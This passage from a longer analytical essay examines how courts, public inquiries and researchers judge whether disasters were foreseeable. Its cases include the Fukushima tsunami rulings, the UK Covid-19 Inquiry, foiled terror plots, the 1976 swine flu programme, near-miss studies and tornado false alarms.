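The larger gap is that nobody has opened the files on warnings that no disaster followed. Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that warning successes may go unnoticed even inside the government, because "a non-event attracts no attention". If an enemy drops a plan after losing surprise, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. If the O-rings had held on 28 January, the 53°F recommendation would have looked like a false alarm too, and managers might have cited it the next time engineers complained about the cold. Investigators would not have collected the memos of 1978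 and 1979, and probably no one would have noticed that Miller never got an answer.

To find out how unusual Challenger's file was, a historian would have to read the files on the 24 earlier shuttle flights just as closely, and for every critical part. Vaughan came closest by following the booster joint through all the flights that landed safely, but she chose that joint because it was the part that failed on Challenger.

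## How courts and public inquiries have judged foreseeability

Unlike historians, courts must reach a verdict and public inquiries must publish findings even when the records are ambiguous. Japanese courts have ruled several times on whether anyone should have foreseen the tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. In Britain, an inquiry has judged whether the government should have planned for a pandemic like Covid-19. In both countries, officials had described something close to the disaster in writing years before it happened.

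### The estimate at Fukushima

In 2002 a Japanese government assessment of long-term earthquake risk allowed for an earthquake of magnitude 8.2, according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that in 2008 a subsidiary of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, estimated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. That July Sakae Muto, deputy chief of TEPCO's nuclear division, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to check the estimate instead of ordering protective work. In March 2011, 32 months later, a tsunami of up to 15 metres flooded the plant and disabled its emergency generators.

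JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) attributes a wave height of 15.6 metres to the 2002 assessment itself. More likely, the government's researchers estimated the earthquake and TEPCO's subsidiary calculated the wave height from that estimate.

In 2008, TEPCO's managers had an estimate of the wave's height but were unsure whether to believe it. Neither Amano's "simply unthinkable" nor Kroll and colleagues' "well-known beforehand" describes that situation. Muto had noticed the danger and asked for a second opinion, and while he waited he neither accepted the risk nor rejected the warning, so his case doesn't match any of the three histories of the town's pumps either.

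### Six rulings on one tsunami

In February 2016, lawyers acting as prosecutors indicted Muto and two other former Tepco executives for negligence (The Japan Times, 2025). The case concerned the deaths of 44 people, mostly sick and elderly, whom the accident had forced to evacuate. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The Tokyo High Court upheld the verdicts in 2023. In March 2025 the Supreme Court did the same for Muto and Ichiro Takekuro; the third defendant had died. According to Newsday, the court ruled that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size.

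Evacuees had meanwhile sued the state for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. The government replied that the 2002 assessment was unreliable and that no order would have prevented the accident because the real tsunami differed from the forecast, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Court Rules "No State Responsibility for Fukushima Nuclear Accident"*. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the claims, with three of its four judges finding the state not responsible. The majority based its decision on whether an order would have prevented the accident. It found that a seawall designed for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake would very probably not have kept out the water from the actual earthquake, which JAIF gives as magnitude 9.1.

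Less than four weeks later, the Tokyo District Court ruled on a suit by 48 TEPCO shareholders against former executives. It found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it, and took a similar view of the 2008 estimate. It called Muto's decision to wait "unforgivable". According to *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022), the court also found that the executives could have prevented the disaster by taking the data more seriously. It ordered four of the executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022).

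On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment, finding that the tsunami had not been foreseeable. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" requiring immediate measures.

| Court and date | Who had to answer | Result | What decided it |
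|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court 2019, High Court 2023, Supreme Court March 2025 | Former executives, on criminal charges | Not guilty | Foreseeability |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | The state | Not liable | Whether a seawall would have prevented the flood |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Four former executives, sued for damages | Liable for 13.32 trillion yen | Credibility of the warning, which made the tsunami foreseeable |
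| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | The same four | Not liable | Foreseeability, because the warning was not pressing |

The rulings of June and July 2022 could both be right, although they appear to conflict. The Supreme Court considered a seawall, which has to hold back the whole wave. A cheaper precaution, such as a backup generator on high ground, might have worked where a wall would have failed, because the generator only has to stay dry.

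Foreseeability is harder to settle because the warning came close to the actual height of the wave but assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.2, and the actual earthquake, at 9.1, released about 22 times as much energy. Whether TEPCO's engineers seem to have predicted the disaster therefore depends on whether one compares the waves or the earthquakes. The Supreme Court said that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, although TEPCO had an estimate of about that size in its files. The judges must have meant that the estimate was not reliable enough to oblige anyone to act on it.

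The criminal courts may have acquitted men whom a civil court held liable because prosecutors need stronger proof than shareholders do, but the standard of proof cannot explain why two civil courts disagreed about the same four defendants. The civil courts differed on whether people at the time could have told this warning apart from others that deserved less attention.

Every judge in these cases knew how high the water had risen, yet four of the five rulings on foreseeability went in favour of the executives. Knowing the outcome therefore does not always lead professionals to call it foreseeable, even though experiments have found hindsight bias in judges. The four rulings are not independent, because three came from the same criminal case. The count also does not show whether the July 2022 judges were biased or had read the assessment correctly.

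### Whether a warning has to be pressing

Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the 2025 reversal "logically flawed". IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports his argument that it would excuse anybody from liability for negligence, because nobody can predict earthquakes and tsunamis even today. The objection has force if "pressing" means that the danger must be close in time, since flood authorities build walls without knowing which year the flood will come.

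Suppose, for illustration, that TEPCO's managers had expected such a wave once in 1,000 years. The chance of one arriving in the 32 months after Muto's decision would then have been about 0.27%, which few people would call pressing. But if the loss would be 13 trillion yen, the figure later used in the shareholders' case, the expected loss over those months was about 35 billion yen. Even managers who saw only a one in ten chance that the estimate was right could have justified spending 3.5 billion yen, or about $26 million, on effective interim precautions. On these numbers, the failure would be taking no precautions while the engineers deliberated.

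### A plan for influenza

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's risk assessments contained two infectious disease scenarios. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people and a new non-influenza disease killed 200. Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023, over a quarter of the first figure and more than 1,000 times the second.

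Hallett does not fault the planners for putting influenza first. Her table of past outbreaks lists six respiratory pandemics between 1889 and 2010. Five were influenza, and the cause of the earliest is uncertain. Two severe coronavirus diseases had emerged before Covid-19. SARS, which emerged in 2002, had caused about 8,100 known cases worldwide, and MERS, which emerged in 2012, had caused about 2,500.

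The weaker assumption was that any other new disease would stay small, because two outbreaks that stayed small are poor evidence that a third would. The health department based that scenario on SARS alone, although the expert committee advising it in 2013 had said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger.

Planners also assumed they could adapt the influenza plan to other diseases. The 2011 national strategy included this assumption, which people summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, could not recall a debate about including other pandemics. This assumption comes closest to being fully unexamined, since it was stated openly and nobody seems to have tested it. The government virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

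The 2011 strategy also assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the Inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza. Parts of this assumption had already been examined. Hancock said that ministers reaffirmed the policy of advising the public instead of compelling it in 2017. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment unevenly for prevention. He repeated the point twice in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record".

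### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016 health officials held Exercise Alice, a rehearsal of a MERS outbreak in England. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed the previous year's outbreak in South Korea, where authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. They also discussed whether Britain should make isolation compulsory or voluntary. They produced 12 actions, including a diagnostic test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

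The health department never assigned the 12 actions to anyone. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, said the department had partly pursued some of them. Nobody wrote the paper on South Korea or finished the planning for quarantine. A separate project on quarantine in East Asia had stopped by September 2016, when the department was cutting back its workload.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days. They rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic affecting up to half the population, so they could not practise stopping the disease early. The official report found that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Nobody mentioned that finding at a ministerial meeting chaired by the prime minister in February 2017, but those present asked for planning that covered different kinds of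 pandemic and more radical ways to control transmission. The officials' work plan two months later included neither. The board responsible for the plan did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

Exercise Alice covered tracing and quarantine for a few dozen cases of a coronavirus, and Exercise Cygnus covered a national influenza epidemic. According to Hallett, nobody at the health department or Public Health England looked at both and asked how the country might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

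Officials had examined quarantine and dropped it, but they seem never to have examined the assumption that only influenza could spread on a national scale. Completing the 12 actions might not have changed much by itself. Public Health England considered a few hundred cases a large outbreak, and testing scaled up to that level would have fallen far short in 2020. South Korea, Taiwan and Britain had each prepared for the last disease that worried them. South Korea had built its laboratory network after a real MERS outbreak, Taiwan could test quickly because of its experience with SARS, and Britain wrote its strategy after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

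### How the first report handled hindsight

Some inquiries, such as the 9/11 Commission, discuss hindsight in general terms before judging anyone. *The Conduct of the Inquiry*, from an earlier British inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol, includes a section on the dangers of hindsight. Hallett instead dealt with the problem at particular points in her argument.

Several witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that could not reasonably have been foreseen. Hallett disagreed, because SARS and MERS had made it foreseeable that another coronavirus outbreak could reach pandemic scale. Evidence from before 2020 supports her. The World Health Organization listed both diseases as research priorities in 2017 and 2018, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. But the WHO left influenza off because vaccines already existed, so the list did not show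 whether coronaviruses were a greater threat than influenza. Hallett accepted that it would have been unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen, and that a false alarm can do disproportionate damage.

Hallett thinks the planners gave too much weight to likelihood and should also have planned for improbable events with huge effects, so her criticism does not depend on a coronavirus pandemic having looked likely in 2019. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team that produced the risk assessments, replied that more pandemic scenarios would have taken resources her team did not have. Hallett's scientific witnesses suggested that a government could instead build general capabilities, such as testing and contact tracing, that would help against many diseases, so it would not need to guess which warning is right.

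Elsewhere Hallett argues from the outcome, writing that the devastation of Covid-19 plainly would have made earlier investment in testing and tracing worthwhile. A planner in 2018 could not have known about that devastation, but did have the department's estimate of a 3% chance of a pandemic each year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century. Those three killed an average of about 90,000 people each in Britain, which implies about 2,700 expected deaths a year. Such figures could have justified substantial spending before Covid-19, though they don't show that testing and tracing would have been the best use of the money.

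Ten of the people and organisations that gave evidence blamed "groupthink" for the flawed planning, among them a former prime minister, a former chancellor and a former health secretary. Two other witnesses disagreed. The word is convenient for people who held those posts because it spreads responsibility over everybody. Hallett asked how groupthink had come about and concluded that either no one had thought about the neglected questions, or no one had persuaded enough colleagues to consider them and act.

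The remedies for those two possibilities differ. Hallett's proposed "red teams" of outside critics could help if nobody had thought of the question. They would help less when an adviser like Walport had already raised a problem three times. Hallett's recommendation that governments publish an action plan within six months of every exercise is better suited to what happened after Alice.

### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

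Hallett (2025), in *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*, examined the decisions ministers took during the pandemic. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the response as often "too little, too late". The British government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown a week later. The executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

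In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised this sentence. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* explains that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstate the certainty of a model's results. The summary also misdescribed the scenario. The modeller, Neil Ferguson, confirmed that he had moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. Moving the lockdown alone would therefore probably have saved fewer lives than the summary claimed.

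In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and said that the main report used more cautious words. He added that the published paper had not made the scenario clear, and that the finding on timing did not depend on the model. Hallett had accepted "the consensus of the evidence" that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, a conclusion the regulator had not disputed.

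Even a perfect model would only estimate the effect of an earlier lockdown. The Inquiry calculated its figure of 23,000 by subtracting modelled deaths from actual deaths, which nobody could have done in March 2020. The consensus is similarly weak evidence of foresight, because the witnesses by then knew the death toll.

Other critics argue that the Inquiry takes the effectiveness of lockdowns for granted. Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, an open letter from a group of academics, argues that plans before 2020 reflected a consensus that the evidence for such measures was weak and the likely harm substantial. On that view, planners had considered lockdowns and rejected them for good reasons. The 2011 strategy's strong presumption against compulsion gives this some support. But Hallett found no reference in the strategy to suppressing a virus, and officials had shelved their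 work on quarantine for lack of time. An opinion article on UnHerd (2025) goes further and calls the Inquiry's conclusion predetermined by its terms of reference and its choice of witnesses.

### Why inquiries tend to find an assumption

Terms of reference influence what an inquiry can find. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, set those of the Covid-19 Inquiry after a public consultation that drew more than 20,000 responses, and they included learning lessons for the future. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett put her first task as "Were we ready? If not, why not?" After so many deaths, she could hardly have answered yes to the first question, and almost any failed plan contains a false assumption that can be given as the answer to the second. An inquiry that decided nobody could have foreseen the problem would also have few recommendations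 to make.

A criminal court can acquit because a disaster was unforeseeable, and the defendants' lawyers argue for that outcome. This may partly explain why Japanese courts mostly found the tsunami unforeseeable, while Amano blamed a shared belief that nobody had challenged. The two findings are compatible, because an industry can hold a false belief without any one manager being guilty of negligence.

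Lawyers may also be less suited than historians to working out what people assumed at the time. *The benefit of hindsight*, a paper published by King's College London, describes a lawyer as someone who answers the question asked. Historians pay more attention to those assumptions and less to individual responsibility.

A strength of statutory inquiries is that they can compel people to produce documents, a power that Hallett had and most of the expert commissions in other countries lack. The association representing English and Welsh councils, for example, did not know of Exercise Alice until the Inquiry's work brought it to light in 2022. The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) counts 2 million documents examined and 180,000 judged relevant. The people who sorted them knew that the disease had been a coronavirus, so Alice, an exercise about a coronavirus, was bound to stand out. To learn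 whether officials treated Alice worse than other exercises, somebody would also have to follow up the actions from rehearsals of floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. Hallett did look beyond Alice, and found that officials often recorded the lessons of pandemic exercises and then forgot them. This neglect seems to have been routine, and it would have attracted little notice if Covid-19 had not spread beyond Wuhan.

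Ministers set up inquiries into events that have caused public concern, as the Public Administration Select Committee's *Government by Inquiry* describes, so the cases are already selected by outcome. One useful British exception is Deirdre Hine's review of the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out to be mild. In 2010 she called the response "proportionate and effective", but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. She also reported unease that people might read a worst-case scenario as a prediction. Hallett made much the same two criticisms 14 years later. Hallett thinks the mildness of the 2009 pandemic gave governments a false sense of security. The health department published its 2011 strategy in response to Hine's review and did not update it before Covid-19.

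## Studies that include the disasters that did not happen

Reviews like Hine's are too rare to supply many comparison cases, so researchers have had to look for foiled attacks and accidents prevented by luck. A few have avoided picking cases by comparing every country, or every tornado warning, whether or not a disaster followed.

### Attacks that somebody stopped

After a surprise attack, investigators nearly always find that a warning was available. In the Belfer Center brief *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), the former naval intelligence officer Erik Dahl calls this the "first law of intelligence failure", a phrase from the scholar James Wirtz. Dahl argues that studying only successful attacks shows how intelligence fails but reveals little about how it succeeds. His book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) therefore compares failures with successes, pairing Pearl Harbor with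 the Battle of Midway, and the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa with a plot against New York that the FBI stopped in 1993.

The New York plot can be compared more closely with the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993, in which Islamist extremists killed six people. A few months later, the FBI arrested another group that was planning to bomb the United Nations headquarters, a federal building and two road tunnels. An informant had joined the plotters, and agents caught them mixing fuel and fertiliser in steel drums. The agencies that stopped this plot had missed the first, so Dahl doubts that reorganising them was the answer.

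He concludes that defenders succeed when they have a precise warning of a particular attack and a decision-maker willing to act on it, not when their analysis is more imaginative. This weakens the case for scenario audits, which rely on imagination, and conflicts with the 9/11 Commission's view that better methods of imagining attacks might have helped.

But Midway came six months after Pearl Harbor, and the New York arrests came soon after the World Trade Center bombing, so in both cases the people who listened had recently suffered an attack. Dahl thinks the bombing pushed the New York police to look for similar groups and their superiors to pay attention. The comparison therefore can't show how to make leaders receptive before their first disaster.

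It can also be hard to tell whether precise intelligence or receptive leaders were missing. In his review *Constructing Cassandra*, Burkett (2017), a member of the CIA's history staff, objects that when leaders reject a warning, Dahl blames the agency for not making it clear or specific enough. Two reviewers in Strategic Studies Quarterly describe Dahl's account of Pearl Harbor differently. Herman Reinhold says Dahl found both too little precise intelligence and a poor response to it, while Jamie Sculerati says Dahl found that the information was available but the commanders were not receptive. If a warning counts as specific only once somebody has acted on it, the theory can't predict any case, even though it can explain every case afterward.

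For a larger test, Dahl compiled a list of failed plots against American targets. *The Plots that Failed* (2011) covers 176 plots between 1987 and October 2010, and the book extends the list to 227. He counted a plot as failed if the plotters never carried it out, or if they killed none of their targets and did no significant damage. People outside the group stopped 128 of the 176 plots. Another 15 failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and it is unclear why the other 24 failed.

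Of the 89 plots that outsiders stopped within the United States, 66 involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. In one of them, six men took a training video to a shop to have it copied onto a DVD. An employee saw men in the video firing what looked like automatic rifles, talked it over with his family and called the police the next day. Intercepted communications helped stop only 11 of the 89.

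Dahl points out that these figures have the usual weakness of a study that selects on the outcome. Informants and tips may be just as common before attacks that succeed. A flight school, for example, tipped off the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui less than a month before September 11.

Dahl later worked on a project that included successful attacks. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots since 1993. Of these, 25 (21%) had at least some success, including 15 that succeeded completely. Among people who acted alone, 63% had some success. This fits Dahl's view, since informants have nothing to report if a plotter confides in nobody. But armed assaults were more common among successful attacks and bombings among foiled ones, so the choice of weapon may explain part of the gap.

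Nobody knows how many of the foiled plots would have become attacks. In 12 of them, the authorities knew of the plan from the first statement of intent and let it run to the final stage. Most of these were stings in which undercover officers supplied harmless weapons. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016), in *American jihadi terrorism*, note that civil rights groups have asked whether the police largely manufactured some plots. If half of the 96 unsuccessful plots would have come to nothing anyway, then 25 of 73 real threats succeeded, a success rate of 34% instead of 21%.

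Gruenewald and colleagues deal with part of the problem by defining a plot more strictly. They require at least one overt act, such as buying a weapon, and they separate plots against a named target from plots against a general type of victim. Anyone comparing disasters with near-disasters in any field needs a similar rule, because the comparison depends on whether the near-disasters really came close to being disasters.

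### A pandemic that never arrived

In 1976 the American government prepared for an influenza pandemic that didn't come. A new strain had infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole population by the end of the year. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

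Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. On 16 December the government suspended it because of evidence that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote that "the killer never came". The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, had requested the study so that he could learn from the episode.

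They found that Sencer had tied two decisions to one deadline. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks so that they could buy eggs to grow the vaccine in, but nobody needed to decide in March whether to vaccinate 200 million people.

The programme also depended on many assumptions that nobody had set out together. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg list more than a dozen. Planners assumed that one dose per person would be enough, that the states could run the clinics, that three months would suffice, and that manufacturers would not need a new liability law. But officials had trouble settling the dose for children, and an insurers' strike delayed the programme until Congress passed a law.

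Ford had no list of assumptions to go back to, so he had no grounds for changing course in July, when no further outbreak had appeared. His advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability was unknown, which had also been true in March.

One scientist, Russell Alexander, had in effect asked Sencer what evidence would make them change the plan, and what they would change it to. This was a more useful question, and Neustadt and Fineberg want officials to answer it before they decide, and to publish their assumptions so that everyone can check them later. Because influenza specialists knew each other well and tended to oversell their case, they also recommend that competent scientists from outside the group test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. A senior health official told them that one day around a table, thinking of everything that could go wrong,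 would have been enough for practical matters.

Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine but held back the injections until a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They concede that this looks attractive in "the hopeful light of hindsight". But the case for it could also have been made in March, when almost everyone Sencer consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not.

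### Opposite lessons from opposite cases

Neustadt and Fineberg's list of the programme's faults includes overconfidence in theories "spun from meagre evidence" and health professionals' zeal to make their superiors do right. If the virus had spread that November, a reviewer could have described the same conduct as foresight and courage, and Alexander's question as hesitation that nearly led to millions of deaths.

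Critics again complained of overreaction in 2009. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who attributed the alarm over that year's swine flu to the World Health Organization's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans".

| Event | What officials did | What happened | Lesson that reviewers drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Began vaccinating the whole population | No pandemic | Commit in stages and plan for the likely case that nothing happens |
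| Swine flu, 2009 | Followed their pandemic plans | A mild pandemic | Stick less rigidly to the plans |
| Covid-19 in Britain | Planned mainly for influenza | More than 225,000 deaths by June 2023 | Plan for improbable events with huge effects |

Someone who read only about false alarms would conclude that officials trust experts too readily and dwell on the worst case, while someone who read only about disasters would conclude that they ignore experts and dwell on the likely case. Combining the two lists is not enough to decide how readily officials should act, because that depends on how often such fears come true and how much harm each response does.

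Suppose one scare in ten turns into a severe pandemic. If preparing a vaccine cost as much each time as the whole 1976 programme, doing it for all ten scares would cost $1.35 billion, much less than a single severe pandemic would. Vaccinating the whole population ten times is harder to justify, since nine of the campaigns would bring side effects and no benefit. A planner who decides separately whether to prepare a vaccine and whether to give it can therefore prepare for nearly every scare without vaccinating everybody each time.

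The advisers in 1976 reasoned without such numbers. Reuel Stallones, who attended the decisive meeting, described their logic as a table with four cells, for a programme or none and a pandemic or none. In the table, public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. The table left out how likely a pandemic was, and it treated a programme without a pandemic as harmless. The programme went ahead and no pandemic came, but the programme caused cases of paralysis and damaged public trust.

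### Lucky escapes

A near miss provides some of the same evidence as a disaster, but it feels like a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants showed outcome bias in favour of the manager who had a lucky near miss, rating that manager about the same as the successful one and differently from the one who failed.

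Dillon and Tinsley then asked whether near misses also change what people do next. In their second experiment, all participants saw the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that this group chose the riskier option more often because the danger felt smaller to them.

Some relief after an escape can be reasonable, just as a year without failure slightly lowered the engineers' estimate of the risk at their dam. But if people already know the failure rate, an escape that depended on chance shouldn't lower their estimate of the risk.

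Some narrow escapes should even cause alarm. Suppose a town's flood wall holds with five centimetres to spare, and engineers have two theories about the river. Under the first, water comes that close to the top once in 100 years and goes over once in 200. Under the second, it comes that close once in 10 years and goes over once in 20. The narrow escape is ten times as likely under the second theory, and so is a flood, so the escape should make the town as worried about the river as a flood would.

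Whether people see this depends on how they interpret the event. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) reproduces the summary of a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. They found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger afterwards and take more risks, while those who interpret it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, says that most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens.

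Near-miss records are a limited source of comparison cases because they contain only the events that somebody regarded as near misses. The people who could report these events tend to see them as successes, as NASA did when it accepted damaged O-rings before Challenger. After an accident, people remember the earlier escapes and report them more carefully.

### Scores published before Covid-19

The Global Health Security Index avoids this problem because it rated countries before anyone knew how they would fare. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and its partners published it in October 2019, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic began. It rated how well each country could prevent, detect and respond to an outbreak, and ranked the United States first and Britain second.

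A useful preparedness index should correlate negatively with deaths, because better-prepared countries should lose fewer people. The first comparisons with COVID-19 deaths found the opposite. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a positive correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation score, which comes from evaluations of countries' health security. By 2022, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published comparisons had found that the index failed its first real test.

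One reason is that well-prepared countries record a larger share of their Covid-19 deaths. If the disease kills 1,000 people per million in a prepared country that records 90% of its deaths, and 2,000 per million in an unprepared country that records 30%, the official figures are 900 and 600, and preparedness appears harmful. Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, because Covid-19 mostly kills old people, who make up a larger share of the population in richer, better-prepared countries.

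*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows the effect of making these corrections in turn. The figures below compare death rates 300 days after each country's first case, adjusted for national income. A ratio of 0.90 means a country scoring ten points higher on the index had a death rate about 10% lower.

| Death rate used | Ratio for ten more points | Margin of error |
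|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for unreported deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for unreported deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The estimate moves from slightly harmful to modestly protective, but the margins of error all overlap, and the last one only just reaches 1. The apparent benefit was larger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84.

The timing of a comparison also affects its result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the countries with higher scores had more deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths per head. Most of these countries have good death records, so better counting is unlikely to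 explain the reversal. Early death tolls depended heavily on where the virus happened to arrive first, so a comparison made in the summer of 2020 was premature.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made the best-known correction in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, in 183 countries. After adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. The result did not hold when they used estimates of excess deaths that relied more on official Covid-19 counts. Excess deaths in countries with poor death records are estimated with a statistical model, so the finding partly depends on which model is right.

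Some members of the team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and they made their corrections after the simple comparison had reflected badly on the index. That is a reason for caution, though adjusting deaths for age and under-reporting is normal practice and can be justified without knowing the result. Choosing the method of comparison before the next pandemic would remove the doubt.

Even a reliable association would leave the cause unclear. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that comparing one set of scores with one death toll per country is a poor way to measure what preparation achieves. They think the scores reflect capacities that are necessary but not sufficient for a good response, because leaders must also use them and the public must trust the leaders. Britain's inquiry found that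 the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", which suggests another problem, since a high score for capacity doesn't show whether a country planned for the right scenario.

### Warnings with a complete record

American weather forecasters log each tornado warning when they issue it and later check whether a tornado came. They also log the tornadoes that struck without a warning. These records, which intelligence agencies and nuclear regulators lack, let forecasters calculate the share of tornadoes they warned about and the share of warnings that no tornado followed (the false-alarm ratio).

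In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter used such records for American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether false alarms cost lives. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, a tornado was expected to kill between 12% and 29% more people and injure between 14% and 32% more. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) describes this as a cry-wolf effect, in which residents who have heard many false alarms are less likely to act on a warning of a real tornado.

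The mechanism behind this result is less certain than the statistics. In surveys, a county's false-alarm ratio doesn't predict how often residents think warnings are wrong, which suggests they don't know the ratio, but it does predict whether they take shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. Still, their result held under several definitions of the area and the period, and it supports Betts's fear that crews on constant alert would stop taking alerts seriously.

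Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed tornadoes. Suppose forecasters who warn readily catch 75 of 100 tornadoes, and a tornado kills one person on average after a warning and 1.5 without one. The total would be 112.5 deaths, compared with 120 if stricter forecasters caught only 60 and residents behaved as before. The stricter policy saves lives only if greater trust in warnings reduces deaths by more than about 6%. A fall of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio would achieve that, even on the lowest estimate from Simmons and Sutter.

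An organisation that collects warnings about its own plans faces the same choice but can't do this calculation. The United States has more than a thousand tornadoes in a typical year, so forecasters soon learn whether a new policy works. A nuclear operator may wait decades for one event, and it may never learn how many of its engineers' other warnings were false unless somebody recorded them all.

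### Prevention that leaves no record

Suppose a clerk in the town with two maps had laid one over the other, noticed the substation and had a generator installed on higher ground. When the river rises, the pumps keep running and the streets stay dry. This isn't even a near miss, because nothing came close to going wrong. No researcher would find the case by searching the news, and the clerk may not know that the generator mattered.

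Such cases can hide the whole benefit of an audit. Suppose there are 100 dangerous assumptions in plants that hold audits and 100 in plants that don't. The audits find 80, and managers correct them before anything happens. In both groups, half of the remaining assumptions lead to a near miss and half to a disaster.

| | Corrected early | Near misses | Disasters | Disasters as a share of recorded events |
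|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with audits | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Plants without audits | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A researcher who compared the near misses with the disasters would conclude that audits made no difference, even though audits had prevented four-fifths of the disasters that would otherwise have happened.

Dahl's evidence against imagination is incomplete because his list contains only plots that somebody formed and somebody else discovered. If an analyst imagined an attack on a building and the owners closed the car park beneath it, the people who might have bombed it would have chosen another target or given up. The list would include a plot foiled by an informant but not the analyst's success. Informants may still be the best way to stop a plot that is under way, but the list can't show whether imagination prevents more plots from starting.

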